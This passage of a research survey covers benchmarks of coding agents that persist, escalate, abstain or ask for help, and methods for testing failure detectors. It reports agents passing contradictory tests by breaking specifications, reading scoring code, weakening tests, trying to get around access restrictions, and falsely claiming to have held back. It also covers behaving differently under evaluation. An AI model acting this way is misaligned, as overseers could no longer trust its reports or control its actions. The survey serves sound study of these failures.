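In a second version of each run, the agent also had a tool for handing the task to a person. Using it ended the run and filed a ticket. The agent's instructions were to use it for lasting faults it could not fix itself.

Among pairs of runs in which the agent collected enough evidence both with and without the tool, the share of runs that used up the budget fell from 34.0% without the tool to 6.7% with it. The average number of calls after the evidence was complete fell from 38.9 to 17.5. The share of runs with an unsafe request after that point, such as an attempt to get around an access restriction, fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. Agents took as long to collect the evidence with the tool as without it, so the tool changed what they did after they had the evidence.

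The table shows the effect on each model when the fault required outside help. GPT-5.6 Terra judged whether each ticket gave the recipient enough information to act.

| Model | Change in calls after evidence | Change in runs out of budget, in points | Runs with a ticket | Tickets with enough information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −8.9 | 0.0 | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −42.4 | −40.0 | 93.7% | 69.0% |
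| GPT-5.6 Sol | −6.8 | 0.0 | 90.8% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −30.4 | −36.6 | 82.0% | 76.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −45.0 | −73.3 | 82.0% | 52.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −30.4 | −64.6 | 68.9% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | −4.2 | −0.2 | 49.4% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | −0.9 | −0.6 | 19.7% | 86.9% |

The tool came with new instructions, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. But much of the persistence disappeared without retraining, which suggests that many of these models can stop when stopping is clearly an acceptable result. Codex's checks, described in the previous section, also improved once the researchers told it what the checks were for.

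The tool also caused some agents to give up too soon. In ten runs with a temporary fault, nine by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent handed over the task without a repair, although the environment would have recovered after two failed calls. Terra's success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. The nine early handoffs account for at most 4.4 of those 6.4 percentage points, and the rest may be noise. Across all eight models, the ten handoffs amount to 0.6% of runs with temporary faults, a small loss compared with the steps the tool saved elsewhere.

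### A monitor for agents that ignore the tool

Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely used the escalation tool. It usually submitted its work as unverified, which was honest but did not request the help it needed. Chen and colleagues therefore added a monitor outside the model that applies fixed rules to the errors and repair attempts in the agent's log. When the monitor finds a known pattern, such as a denied edit followed by a failed attempt to change the file's permissions, it reminds the agent to review what it can still do. It also offers a ticket with the errors already filled in, but the agent is free to continue.

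The monitor was tested on 102 SWE-bench Verified tasks that had not been used to design it. After an accepted escalation, a script removed the fault and the agent resumed work with its remaining steps.

| Result for Qwen3-Coder 30B | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked runs that escalated | 16.3% | 42.5% |
| Blocked runs that ended in a successful repair | 7.6% | 21.8% |
| Unblocked tasks solved | 50.3% | 49.0% |

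Assuming every repair followed an escalation, about half of the escalated runs succeeded in both conditions, similar to the success rate on unblocked tasks, so the agent could evidently use the help. But even with the monitor, it failed to escalate in more than half of the blocked runs. The experiment also tested only one model, and only faults whose error patterns the designers knew, so a similar monitor may miss faults that nobody has described.

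### What a useful report contains

An escalation is useful only if the recipient can act on it. The judge checked 3,149 tickets for four kinds of information: what blocked the work, what the agent had already done, what help it needed, and how to tell when work could resume. It rated 74.1% as sufficient and the rest as partly sufficient.

Nearly all the tickets fully described the blocker, the request and the condition for resuming. But 35.7% gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress, including which changes it had saved and whether it had tested them. Of the tickets rated partly sufficient, 97.3% had this omission. A form with separate fields for saved changes, unfinished work and test status might prevent many of these omissions, though Chen and colleagues did not test one.

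The language model that rated the tickets was also one of the eight models under test, and it rated its own tickets highest. The rating was blind to authorship, but the model may still have favored its own style. Nobody tested whether the tickets helped people solve the problem faster.

Reports from an improvement loop need the same information, but the blocker is harder to describe. The table applies the four parts of a ticket to the imaginary agent stalled at 38 of 40 tests.

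| Part of the report | Read-only folder | Tests that may have stopped discriminating |
|---|---|---|
| Blocker | The agent can't edit the source folder, which belongs to another account | The incumbent fails only two tests, both apparently faulty, and the last 30 candidates scored 37 or 38 |
| Progress | Which edits the agent has saved and tested | Which version is running, which recent changes lack independent support, and where to find the old versions and rejected candidates |
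| Request | Permission to write to the folder | Approval of a harder test suite, or trusted labels for a sample of recent work |
| Condition for resuming | The agent can save a file there | The incumbent fails at least eight valid tests, the minimum for PACE at its usual settings |

The agent should also report what it has ruled out, for example by rerunning the current best version to measure noise or by scoring a deliberately damaged version. If either weak tests or a lack of good ideas could explain the record, the agent should say so. It should include the raw results with its summary, because Gao found in an experiment on test records that agents sometimes misstate their evidence even when their verdict is right.

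Most of ImpasseBench's faults are easier to notice than lost discrimination, because eleven of the twelve produce an error, whereas a saturated suite returns ordinary scores. The one silent fault is a bug that is already gone, where the agent must check the program's behavior and report that there is nothing to repair. Making escalation easier can't help an agent that hasn't noticed the problem, and adding the escalation tool raised the rate of correct responses to this fault by only 0.7 percentage points, which was not significant.

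### Recognizing when not to act

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can distinguish tasks they should complete from nearly identical ones they should not. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair differ in a single detail of the instruction, the tools or the environment. In one pair, the agent must prepare a briefing from the approved 2024 version of a document. In the task where it should abstain, the file lists 2024 as the approved version but an official registry lists 2025. The agent should point out the conflict and either refuse or ask for clarification.

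An agent scores a point only if it handles both tasks in a pair correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero, and choosing at random scores at most 25%. Of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. Other models have since overtaken both, so the best current agents may score higher.

On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should complete and abstained correctly on 59.1% of the others. If abstention counts as an alarm and every failure to act correctly counts as a false alarm, Youden's J is about 0.40. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at abstaining than at acting.

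In AgentAbstain, the type of problem mattered more than whether it appeared before or during the work. Models handled 67% of pairs correctly when the problem was a missing tool, but only 28% when two sources of evidence conflicted. Evidence also conflicts in an improvement loop when the loop's own score rises and an audit score stays flat. The 28% figure suggests agents may also handle this case poorly, though the conflicts in AgentAbstain concern facts in documents and databases, not two measures of the agent's work.

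Agents had already seen the problem in a tool's output in 74% of the cases where it emerged during the task and they failed to abstain correctly. This matches the pattern in ImpasseBench, although the problems here did not always produce an error.

Agents that should have abstained behaved in four ways:

| Behavior | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Withheld the action and said so | 59.9% |
| Withheld the action without a clear refusal or question | 17.8% |
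| Completed the task as if nothing were wrong | 19.7% |
| Took the action, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

The silent halts resemble the gptme loop that exited early without notifying anyone. They do no immediate damage, but the user doesn't learn that the work needs attention. The last group is rare but can be worse than an ordinary error, because the user is falsely assured that nothing has changed. An operator can guard against it by comparing the agent's report with a log of its actions, which is how the benchmark identified most of these cases.

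Models that performed tasks better did not reliably abstain better. Within a model, success on one side of a pair was nearly unrelated to success on the other, with an average correlation of −0.10. Abstention improved by 13 percentage points within the Claude family and 22 within the Gemini family, but the newer models in those comparisons were also larger. In the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, newer models got better at acting and worse at abstaining.

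### Tests that contradict the specification

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, gave coding agents tests that no correct solution could pass. They changed the expected result of one test, or added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the agents to follow the written specification wherever the tests conflicted with it, so any solution that passed had violated the instructions. These test suites have a true-positive rate of zero because correct solutions never pass. Their J is therefore at most zero, and it is negative whenever an agent finds a way to pass.

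The main instructions told agents to look for flawed tests and to stop and explain if they found one. On 349 SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 still produced a passing solution 54% of the time. It did so on 76% of tasks when the researchers had changed only one expected result.

The agents could not end these runs by reporting the problem. After each failed submission, they received the test results and had to continue. Zhong and colleagues then let them submit a phrase that flagged the task for a person and ended the run. With this option, GPT-5 passed the contradictory tests by violating the specification 9% of the time, down from 54%, and OpenAI's o3 did so 12% of the time, down from 49%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Performance on the original, sound tasks declined slightly. All the models date from 2025, so the rates may differ for current ones, but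 ImpasseBench found that an explicit way to stop had a similar benefit in several newer models.

The wording of the instructions had a large effect on simpler tasks. On short programming problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when the instructions were to stop if a test was flawed rather than to pass all the tests. With the same strict wording, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, similarly strict instructions lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, so most of the improvement there came from the option to end the run.

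Repeated feedback made the problem somewhat worse. When Zhong and colleagues allowed several submissions, the average pass rate rose from 80% to 83% on sound SWE-bench tasks and from 33% to 38% on contradictory ones. An improvement loop resubmits work far more often, so it gives an agent more chances to satisfy a bad test.

Agents in ImpossibleBench could find the fault by comparing a single test with the specification. Saturation creates no such contradiction, because every test in a saturated suite may be correct. To detect it, an agent has to compare results across candidates or rounds. ImpossibleBench therefore measures how an agent responds to a bad test more directly than whether it can notice that a suite is becoming less able to distinguish candidates.

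### Questions that agents don't ask

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh et al., 2026) removes necessary information from 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks. Each task has three to five gaps, such as an undefined term or two contradictory requirements. The agent can ask a simulated person, who provides the missing information only if the question addresses a real gap. The agent must resolve every gap to complete the task, so guessing rarely works.

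When given all the information, the four models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 64% to 88% of the software tasks within three attempts. When they had to ask for it, they solved only 5% to 38% of the database tasks and 2% to 12% of the software tasks.

| Best result, Claude Opus 4.6 | Database tasks | Software tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with full information | 91% | 69% |
| Solved when it had to ask | 38% | 12% |
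| Gaps it asked about | 62% | 36% |
| Questions that addressed a gap | 62% | 28% |

An agent fails a task if it misses even one necessary question, so missing a moderate share of questions greatly lowers its success rate. If an agent asks about each of four gaps 62% of the time, independently, it resolves all four in only 15% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would resolve all four at least once about 38% of the time, which happens to equal Opus 4.6's success rate.

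The gaps usually appeared during the work. In a related test on the database tasks, Opus 4.6 asked about 63% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it could read only the task description. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of them.

Agents did not always ask for help when they noticed a gap. In 45% of the cases where Opus 4.6 failed to respect the limits of the task, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted the work anyway. The GPT models more often proceeded on wrong assumptions without noticing a gap. A tool for asking questions would help agents more when they know they are stuck.

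In a follow-up, Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, ran the tasks in commercial coding tools. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Antigravity all have built-in ways to ask the user a question, but the agents rarely used them. In some cases, the surrounding software discouraged or blocked questions once implementation had begun. So agents ask rarely partly because of how companies configure their products, which a developer can change without retraining the model.

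Snorkel AI's Chris Glaze (2026) suggests in *Ping or Peek* that agents may fail to ask for help and exploit the scoring for the same reason. Agents don't consistently ask about ambiguous tasks, and they sometimes read accessible scoring code to infer the expected answer. Glaze hypothesizes that pressure to finish without help encourages them to bypass the user. This fits the incentive argument, since an agent that reads the answer earns the full reward without the drawbacks of asking. It is also a practical reason to keep scoring code out of the agent's reach, so that asking is the only way to resolve an ambiguity.

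### Rewarding useful questions

The simplest way to train an agent to ask for help is to reward asking. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and asking earns a points, the agent should ask when its chance of being right is below (a + c)/(1 + c). With c = 0 and a = 0.3, that threshold is 30%. But early in training, an agent with a 10% chance of solving each hard task would earn more by asking at once than by attempting any of them, so it might never learn to solve them.

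Elfeki and colleagues reduced this risk by rewarding only questions that addressed a real gap. Each useful question earned 0.3 points, and each irrelevant or repeated one lost 0.1. At the end, the agent also earned up to 1 point, in proportion to the share of gaps it had found. They trained Qwen3 32B, a small open model, on 120 tasks in one field and tested it on 30 others.

On these unseen tasks, the trained model asked about more of the gaps, a smaller share of its questions were irrelevant, and it solved more tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also improved on software tasks, and vice versa, though less than a model trained in the same field. This is evidence that the model learned something general about when to ask. The size of the improvement is uncertain because each field had only 30 test tasks. The benchmark also makes every answer necessary, so asking better questions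 should raise the success rate almost automatically.

The reward can still favor asking too many questions. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one earns 0.3 points immediately and 0.25 at the end. A question is worth asking if its chance of success exceeds about 15%, so an agent could ask five useless questions for every useful one and still gain reward. The trained model did not do this, but longer training might lead it to. A higher penalty for irrelevant questions would raise the 15% threshold but might discourage exploration early on.

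Elfeki and colleagues score an agent's questions by the harmonic mean of precision, the share of questions that address a gap, and recall, the share of gaps the agent asks about. Asking too many questions or too few therefore lowers the score. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but 8% precision, and scores 14.5%. An escalation rule for an improvement loop needs a similar balance, because a person who receives many needless reports may start to ignore them.

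### Other ways to price a question

Several other methods estimate whether a question is worth asking. Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, choose questions by their expected value of perfect information, which is how much better the agent would do on average if it knew the answer. Suppose an instruction has two equally likely meanings, and correct work earns 1 point while wrong work loses 3. Guessing earns −1 point on average and knowing the meaning earns 1, so the answer is worth 2 points before subtracting any penalty for asking. Their method also penalizes redundant questions.

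An answer has no value by this measure if it would not change the agent's next action. If the imaginary agent would reject a candidate regardless of what one more human label showed, it should use that label elsewhere. Asking whether it may replace its saturated tests is more valuable, because the answer determines whether further rounds can make progress.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* trains agents to ask for clarification by rewarding questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025) uses a model that scores partial work to train an agent when to request help, aiming to avoid both overconfidence and constant requests. If the scoring model can't tell good partial work from bad, the agent may learn to ask at the wrong times.

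Telling an agent the costs can help even without changing the reward. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) gives an agent estimates of how likely different situations are before it decides whether to investigate further or commit to an answer, such as whether to test an assumption or write a program at once. This information led to better choices on question answering and a simplified coding task, and the advantage remained after agents with and without it were trained with reinforcement learning. An improvement loop could likewise give its agent the measured noise floor, the number of valid tests the incumbent still fails, and the cost of a human review.

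None of these experiments trains an agent on a feedback signal that has stopped discriminating. Elfeki and colleagues could reward the right questions because they had removed the information themselves and kept a list of what was missing. Training an agent to report that a test suite has stopped discriminating would similarly require runs in which the trainers know whether and when that happened. It would also require similar-looking runs in which the suite still discriminates, including some where the score is flat because no better version exists. Otherwise, the agent could earn the reward by reporting every plateau. The reward would have to be based on what the trainers know, because the score can't show whether the agent was right to question it.

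## How to test whether a detection method works

Testing a detector requires runs in which the feedback signal stopped discriminating at a known time, and similar runs in which it kept discriminating. Ordinary logs rarely provide either, because nobody recorded when the signal failed. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026), which reviews ways to evaluate detectors of changes in data streams, recommends artificial streams for the same reason. It also warns that the accuracy of the system using a detector does not reliably measure how good the detector is.

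The practical solution is to break the feedback signal on purpose. Software engineers have long done something similar to check their test suites.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing adds small faults to copies of a program and counts how many the tests catch. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) calls each altered copy a mutant and defines the mutation score as the share of mutants that make a test fail. Suppose a shop's program gives free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, and a mutant gives it only above 50. Both versions pass tests with orders of 20 and 80 euros, so the mutant survives. A test with an order of exactly 50 euros would catch it.

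Some mutants behave just like the original program, so no test can catch them. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) notes that no general procedure can identify all such mutants, though they are usually rare. Others change the program's behavior in ways nobody cares about. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021) reports that developers at Google initially called 85% of the mutants they saw unproductive. A second Google study, *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), argues that a mutant is worth a test only if tests that catch it would also catch real faults.

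Researchers disagree about how well a suite's ability to catch mutants predicts its ability to catch real faults. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) cites evidence that carefully chosen mutants are a good guide to real faults, while faults planted by hand can make a suite look worse than it is. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) cites a large study in which mutation scores correlated weakly with real fault detection among suites of similar size. A surviving mutant is therefore good evidence of a particular gap in a suite, but a high mutation score is weaker evidence that the suite will catch real faults.

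Mutation testing can also expose tests that an agent has weakened. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) found that coding agents sometimes loosened or dropped checks to make their tests pass, and the resulting tests missed planted faults.

### A fault-injection study of clinical judges

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) applied the same idea to language-model judges. Ghafouri took 193 correct records of an agent's work in a simulated hospital system and made 416 copies with one error each, such as a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory check. Six open models then judged the originals and the copies separately.

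The main measure is paired discrimination:

Δ = (pairs with only the faulty copy flagged − pairs with only the original flagged) / all pairs

The score is the share of faulty copies flagged minus the share of originals flagged, which is Youden's J computed on matched pairs. Because the two records in a pair differ only in the planted error, a judge can't score well just by flagging difficult tasks. Ghafouri also made 60 copies with harmless edits, such as reordered fields, to check that the judges weren't reacting to just any change. These edits had little effect.

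With the full record, the best single judges reached a Δ of 0.81. Combining all six raised it only to about 0.85, because their errors largely overlapped. When the judges were given only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records, yet Δ was about zero. Most of the planted errors left the answer unchanged, so the judges could not detect them from the answer alone.

A rule-based checker combined with a majority of the judges caught 97% of the errors. But Ghafouri had used the same checker to select the originals, so it could not raise a false alarm on any of them. Evaluating the method therefore also requires measuring false alarms separately on ordinary correct work.

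### Building the runs

Testing a detection method in an improvement loop requires a similar experiment in which the experimenter breaks the verifier instead of the work. The experimenter starts with a loop whose tests are known to discriminate and runs it many times, for 40 rounds each. The verifier stays unchanged in some runs, while in the others the experimenter replaces it with a degraded version at a round chosen at random between 10 and 25 and known only to the experimenter.

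| Planted fault | How to create it | What the verifier can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Replace the tests the incumbent fails with ones it passes | Detect damage, but not improvement |
| Random verdicts | Replace each verdict with a coin flip, weighted to match the recent pass rate | Nothing |
| Constant score | Give every version the incumbent's latest score | Nothing |
| Systematic bias | Add points for an irrelevant feature, such as length | Compare versions that have the feature equally often |

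The experimenter can also test milder faults by flipping only some of the verdicts, as Wang and Qi did, or by flipping a few more in each round. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, tested ten change detectors on 16 data streams and found that they generally did worse on gradual changes than on abrupt ones. A test with only abrupt failures would probably make a detector look too good.

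If the loop's state is saved just before the switch, the loop can be continued from that point twice, once with healthy feedback and once with degraded feedback. This gives the experiment the same paired design as the clinical study. Both runs have the same history, so a lucky start can't explain the difference between them.

The experimenter also needs candidates of known quality. A null change is an exact copy of the incumbent, and testing it shows how often the gate adopts a candidate because of noise alone. The experimenter can create a good change by removing a useful line from the starting instructions and later offering a version that restores it, and a bad change by deleting another useful line. The bad change should do about as little harm as the agent's ordinary poor proposals.

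The gate scores these planted candidates without adopting them. Its J is the share of good candidates it would accept minus the share of bad ones it would accept. Measuring J before and after the switch confirms that the planted fault removed the gate's ability to tell good candidates from bad ones.

The experiment must also vary whether any improvements remain to be found. From a chosen round onward, the experimenter can replace the agent's proposals in some runs with changes that have no effect or make things worse, and keep mixing in good changes in other runs.

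| | Good changes still arrive | No good changes left |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy verifier | Continue | Stop, but keep the tests |
| Degraded verifier | Raise an alarm and replace the tests | Raise an alarm, though new tests would bring no gain |

If the experiment left out healthy runs that level off, a detector that reported every plateau would look excellent.

An audit set scores every version, including the rejected ones, and neither the agent nor the detector has access to the results. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) used such a hidden evaluation to compare five ways of accepting changes. The audit should also run on separate code from the acceptance test. In *MedForge-RSI* (2026), a self-improving system for detecting faked medical images, a five-character bug in the acceptance test made both versions tie on every proposal, and every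 proposal passed. The main evaluation used different code, so the bug did not affect its scores.

### Measuring a detector

An alarm counts as a detection if it comes within a fixed window after the switch, such as ten rounds. Iovine and colleagues count further alarms in the same window as repeats, not false alarms.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Miss rate | Share of degraded runs with no alarm in the window |
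| False alarms | Share of healthy runs with any alarm, and alarms per 100 healthy rounds |
| Detection delay | Rounds from the switch to the first alarm in the window |
| Premature stopping | Share of healthy runs that the detector ends although a continued copy reaches a clearly better audit score |
| Value saved or lost | Audit score of the returned version compared with the same run without the detector, plus the difference in computing and human time |

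No single measure shows whether a detector works. Haug and colleagues (2022), in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, note that a detector that always raises an alarm catches every change, while one that never raises an alarm has no false alarms. Delay can also mislead, because it may be measured only on the changes a detector catches, as *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes of its own delay measure. A detector that catches two of ten failures after one round then looks faster than one that catches all ten after an average of four rounds.

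Papers define "false alarm rate" differently. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* divides the number of false alarms by the length of the data stream, while Iovine and colleagues divide it by the number of all alarms except repeats. The second rate depends on how many runs the experimenter chose to break, so it does not apply to ordinary use.

Iovine and colleagues combine their measures into one score by multiplying the detection rate, the share of alarms that are true, and one minus the delay as a fraction of the window. A detector that catches 80% of failures, with 20% of its alarms false and an average delay of a quarter of the window, scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.48. Another that catches 60%, with no false alarms and an average delay of a fifth of the window, also scores 0.48, though an operator might strongly prefer one of them.

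Assigning points to each outcome makes explicit whether false alarms or missed changes are considered worse. *Detection of data drift and outliers affecting machine learning model performance* (2020) subtracts 1,000 points for a false alarm and 250 for a missed change, which favors cautious detectors. The opposite ratio might suit a loop in which a false alarm only triggers a short audit and a miss lets harmful changes through. Ending a healthy run does more harm than auditing it, so premature stopping needs its own measure.

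Results from one system may not apply to another. When Iovine and colleagues compared three detectors on one data stream, a detector called DDM ranked first with one prediction model and last with another. An experimenter should therefore repeat the test with several agents and underlying models.

The number of runs limits what the experiment can establish. If a detector catches 16 of 20 degraded runs, the 95% interval for its detection rate is about 58% to 92%. It takes at least 59 healthy runs, all without an alarm, to show with 95% confidence that the detector raises false alarms in fewer than 5% of healthy runs, and at least 299 to show the same for 1%. Rounds within a run share a history, so they don't count as separate runs.

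People who build a detector usually want it to succeed, so they should set the thresholds, the window and the rules for excluding runs before they see the results, and someone else should choose which faults to plant. Of the 120 predictions Cao and colleagues recorded in advance, 69 held and 36 failed, so researchers' expectations are a poor substitute for measurement.

### How many alarms are true

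The share of alarms that are true depends heavily on how many runs are degraded. Suppose a detector catches 80% of degraded runs and raises a false alarm in 5% of healthy ones. If one run in twenty is degraded, 1,000 runs contain 50 degraded ones and 950 healthy ones. On average, the detector catches 40 of the degraded runs and wrongly flags 47.5 of the healthy ones, so only 40 / 87.5, or about 46%, of its alarms are true.

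In general, if a share π of runs is degraded, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, the share of true alarms is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

In an experiment where half the runs are degraded, 94% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. If only one run in a hundred is degraded, the figure falls to 14%. The experimenter can measure d and f on any convenient mix of runs, but must then apply the formula with a realistic π.

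The clinical study shows the same effect. Ghafouri calculated that only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct if 1% of records contained an error, compared with 63% if 5% did.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about detecting break-ins to computer systems. Axelsson imagined a site that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector flagged all 20 and only one in every 100,000 harmless records, about a third of its alarms would still be false. Axelsson expected operators to learn to ignore a detector that is usually wrong.

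When failures are rare, reducing false alarms helps more than catching every failure. In the example with one degraded run in twenty, raising the detection rate from 80% to 100% increases the share of alarms that are correct from 46% to only 51%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1%, with detection still at 80%, increases it to 81%.

Requiring a second check to agree can also reduce false alarms. If the second check has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, 93% of the alarms that both raise are true, but both flag only 64% of the degraded runs. Two similar judges would reduce false alarms less, because they tend to make the same errors.

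It also matters whether the 5% applies to a whole run or to a single round. If a detector had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm in each round, it would raise at least one false alarm in 87% of healthy 40-round runs.

### Checking that the experiment could show a benefit

A good detector may appear useless because the experiment gives it no chance to help. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) demonstrates this with a program that invests in a simulated market, which switches between hidden states such as growth and crisis. Alzahrani gave an ideal investor perfect knowledge of the state and measured the gain in its Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk).

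When the investor could only switch between two fixed portfolios, perfect knowledge produced a gain of 0.07 ± 0.08, which might be zero. When it could hold a different portfolio in each state, the gain was 0.28 ± 0.08. The knowledge was the same in both cases, so the first gain was small because the choice of actions was limited.

In an improvement loop, the experimenter should first run a perfect detector, which raises the alarm exactly when the planted fault begins. Suppose the fault is a score ceiling that the incumbent has reached, and the agent may only stop in response. A greedy gate adopts nothing after that point anyway, so even a perfect alarm saves computing time without changing the returned version. If the agent may also move to a harder test suite, the alarm can lead to better versions. When the perfect detector saves no value, a real detector's failure to do so means little.

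Alzahrani separates "unresolved" claims from "unsupported" ones. Giving an investment program the true market state made no detectable difference, but a later component discarded most of that information. The result therefore left unresolved whether better information would help once that component was repaired. Similarly, a test could miss a detector's value if the agent ignores its alarms.

Good outcomes don't prove that a verifier works. When Alzahrani bypassed the program's runtime check, the program's largest loss was 9.9%, the lowest among the attacks compared. This is another reason to measure discrimination directly with planted changes.

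### When the experiment gives away the answer

*A Verifier Can Leak the Answer* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) describes a seemingly sound comparison that could not show which of two methods was better. Zhu and Chang planted faults in a simulated decision program and asked two algorithms to find the faulty parts. One searched for the best possible answer and the other used a quick approximation. Both gave the same answer in all 12 cases and found the exact planted fault in nine.

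An audit showed that the diagnostic checks had already identified the fault, because each check altered one part and then tested that same part. In the nine cases Zhu and Chang examined for this, neither algorithm had anything left to determine. Both algorithms worked correctly, but comparing them on these cases could not distinguish one from the other.

An experiment can accidentally reveal which runs use the degraded verifier. That verifier may respond faster, write its logs in a different format or always take over in round 10. To check for this, the experimenter can build a trivial detector that uses only round numbers, response times and file names. If it can pick out the degraded runs, a more sophisticated detector may be using the same clues. Easy faults can also make a comparison between methods uninformative, because almost any method will detect a constant score. The experimenter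 should therefore report results separately for each fault and include some faults mild enough for good and bad detectors to perform differently.

Zhu and Chang's redesigned method abstains when it has too little evidence. It first checks that the program used a part often enough in normal operation, then that the normal and current records are comparable. Of 72 combinations of part and operating condition, 55 passed the first check and 54 of those passed the second. None of the 20 parts tested for false alarms produced one, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 13.9%.

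How often the program used the altered behavior predicted detection better than how much of the part had changed. A fault in a feedback loop can likewise have no effect during a run. For example, if a judge is biased toward long answers but all the candidates are equally short, the bias does no harm, and a detector that watches the judge's scores has nothing to find. The experimenter should record such a run as untested, not as a miss. The results should also include how often the detector gave a verdict, because a detector that abstains on every hard case can look very accurate.

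### What planted failures cannot show

Natural failures may look different from planted ones. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built monitors that learn what an agent's healthy runs look like and raise an alarm when a run departs from them. The monitors caught between 48% and 100% of planted endless loops, depending on the dataset. Of 30 runs without planted faults, 11 failed naturally. The monitors caught only one of three invented figures, ranked the failures no better than chance, and raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs.

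The natural sample was small and used a higher temperature, which makes output more varied, so the nature of the failures may not explain the whole drop. Seven of the 11 failures were runs that ended without an answer, and a five-line check for a missing answer caught all seven. The monitors also failed when Dubey moved them to a different model without recalibrating them.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) reports a similar limit in a live agent system. Wu wrote rules from past incidents to detect reports in which the system had turned an internal error into plausible text. The rules caught all six known failures with no false alarms on four clean samples, but missed all four examples of new kinds of failure. Of 24 recorded incidents, 16 left no trace in the text the detector checks. The detector raised no alarms during 12 days of live use, and Wu followed a rule set in advance and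 reported its accuracy as undefined.

Making planted errors more realistic may not be enough. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) planted errors that included nearly all the mistakes a model made naturally, yet training on them did not teach models to correct themselves. That experiment concerned training, so it is only indirect evidence about detectors.

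An agent may also behave differently if it suspects a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could tell records of evaluations from records of real use. A model's score was the chance that it rated a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real record. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89.

The evidence is mixed on whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which altering models' awareness of tests changed their safety-related behavior, in different directions for different models, and another in which adding or removing stated suspicions had little or no effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained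 to act differently when it recognized a test.

An agent that suspects a planted fault might inspect its tests more carefully than usual, which would make it look better at detecting failures than it is. A fixed statistical rule stays the same when the agent is suspicious, though the agent's proposals might still change. The experimenter can check for this problem by asking another model to tell the test runs from ordinary ones. Both sets of runs should come from the same agent, because Li and colleagues found that how test-like a record seemed depended partly on which model produced it.

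Random audits of ordinary runs would provide natural failures and an estimate of how common they are. The audits must include runs without an alarm, because any misses will be among those runs. If one run in twenty is degraded, an experimenter would need to audit about 400 runs to find 20 natural failures.
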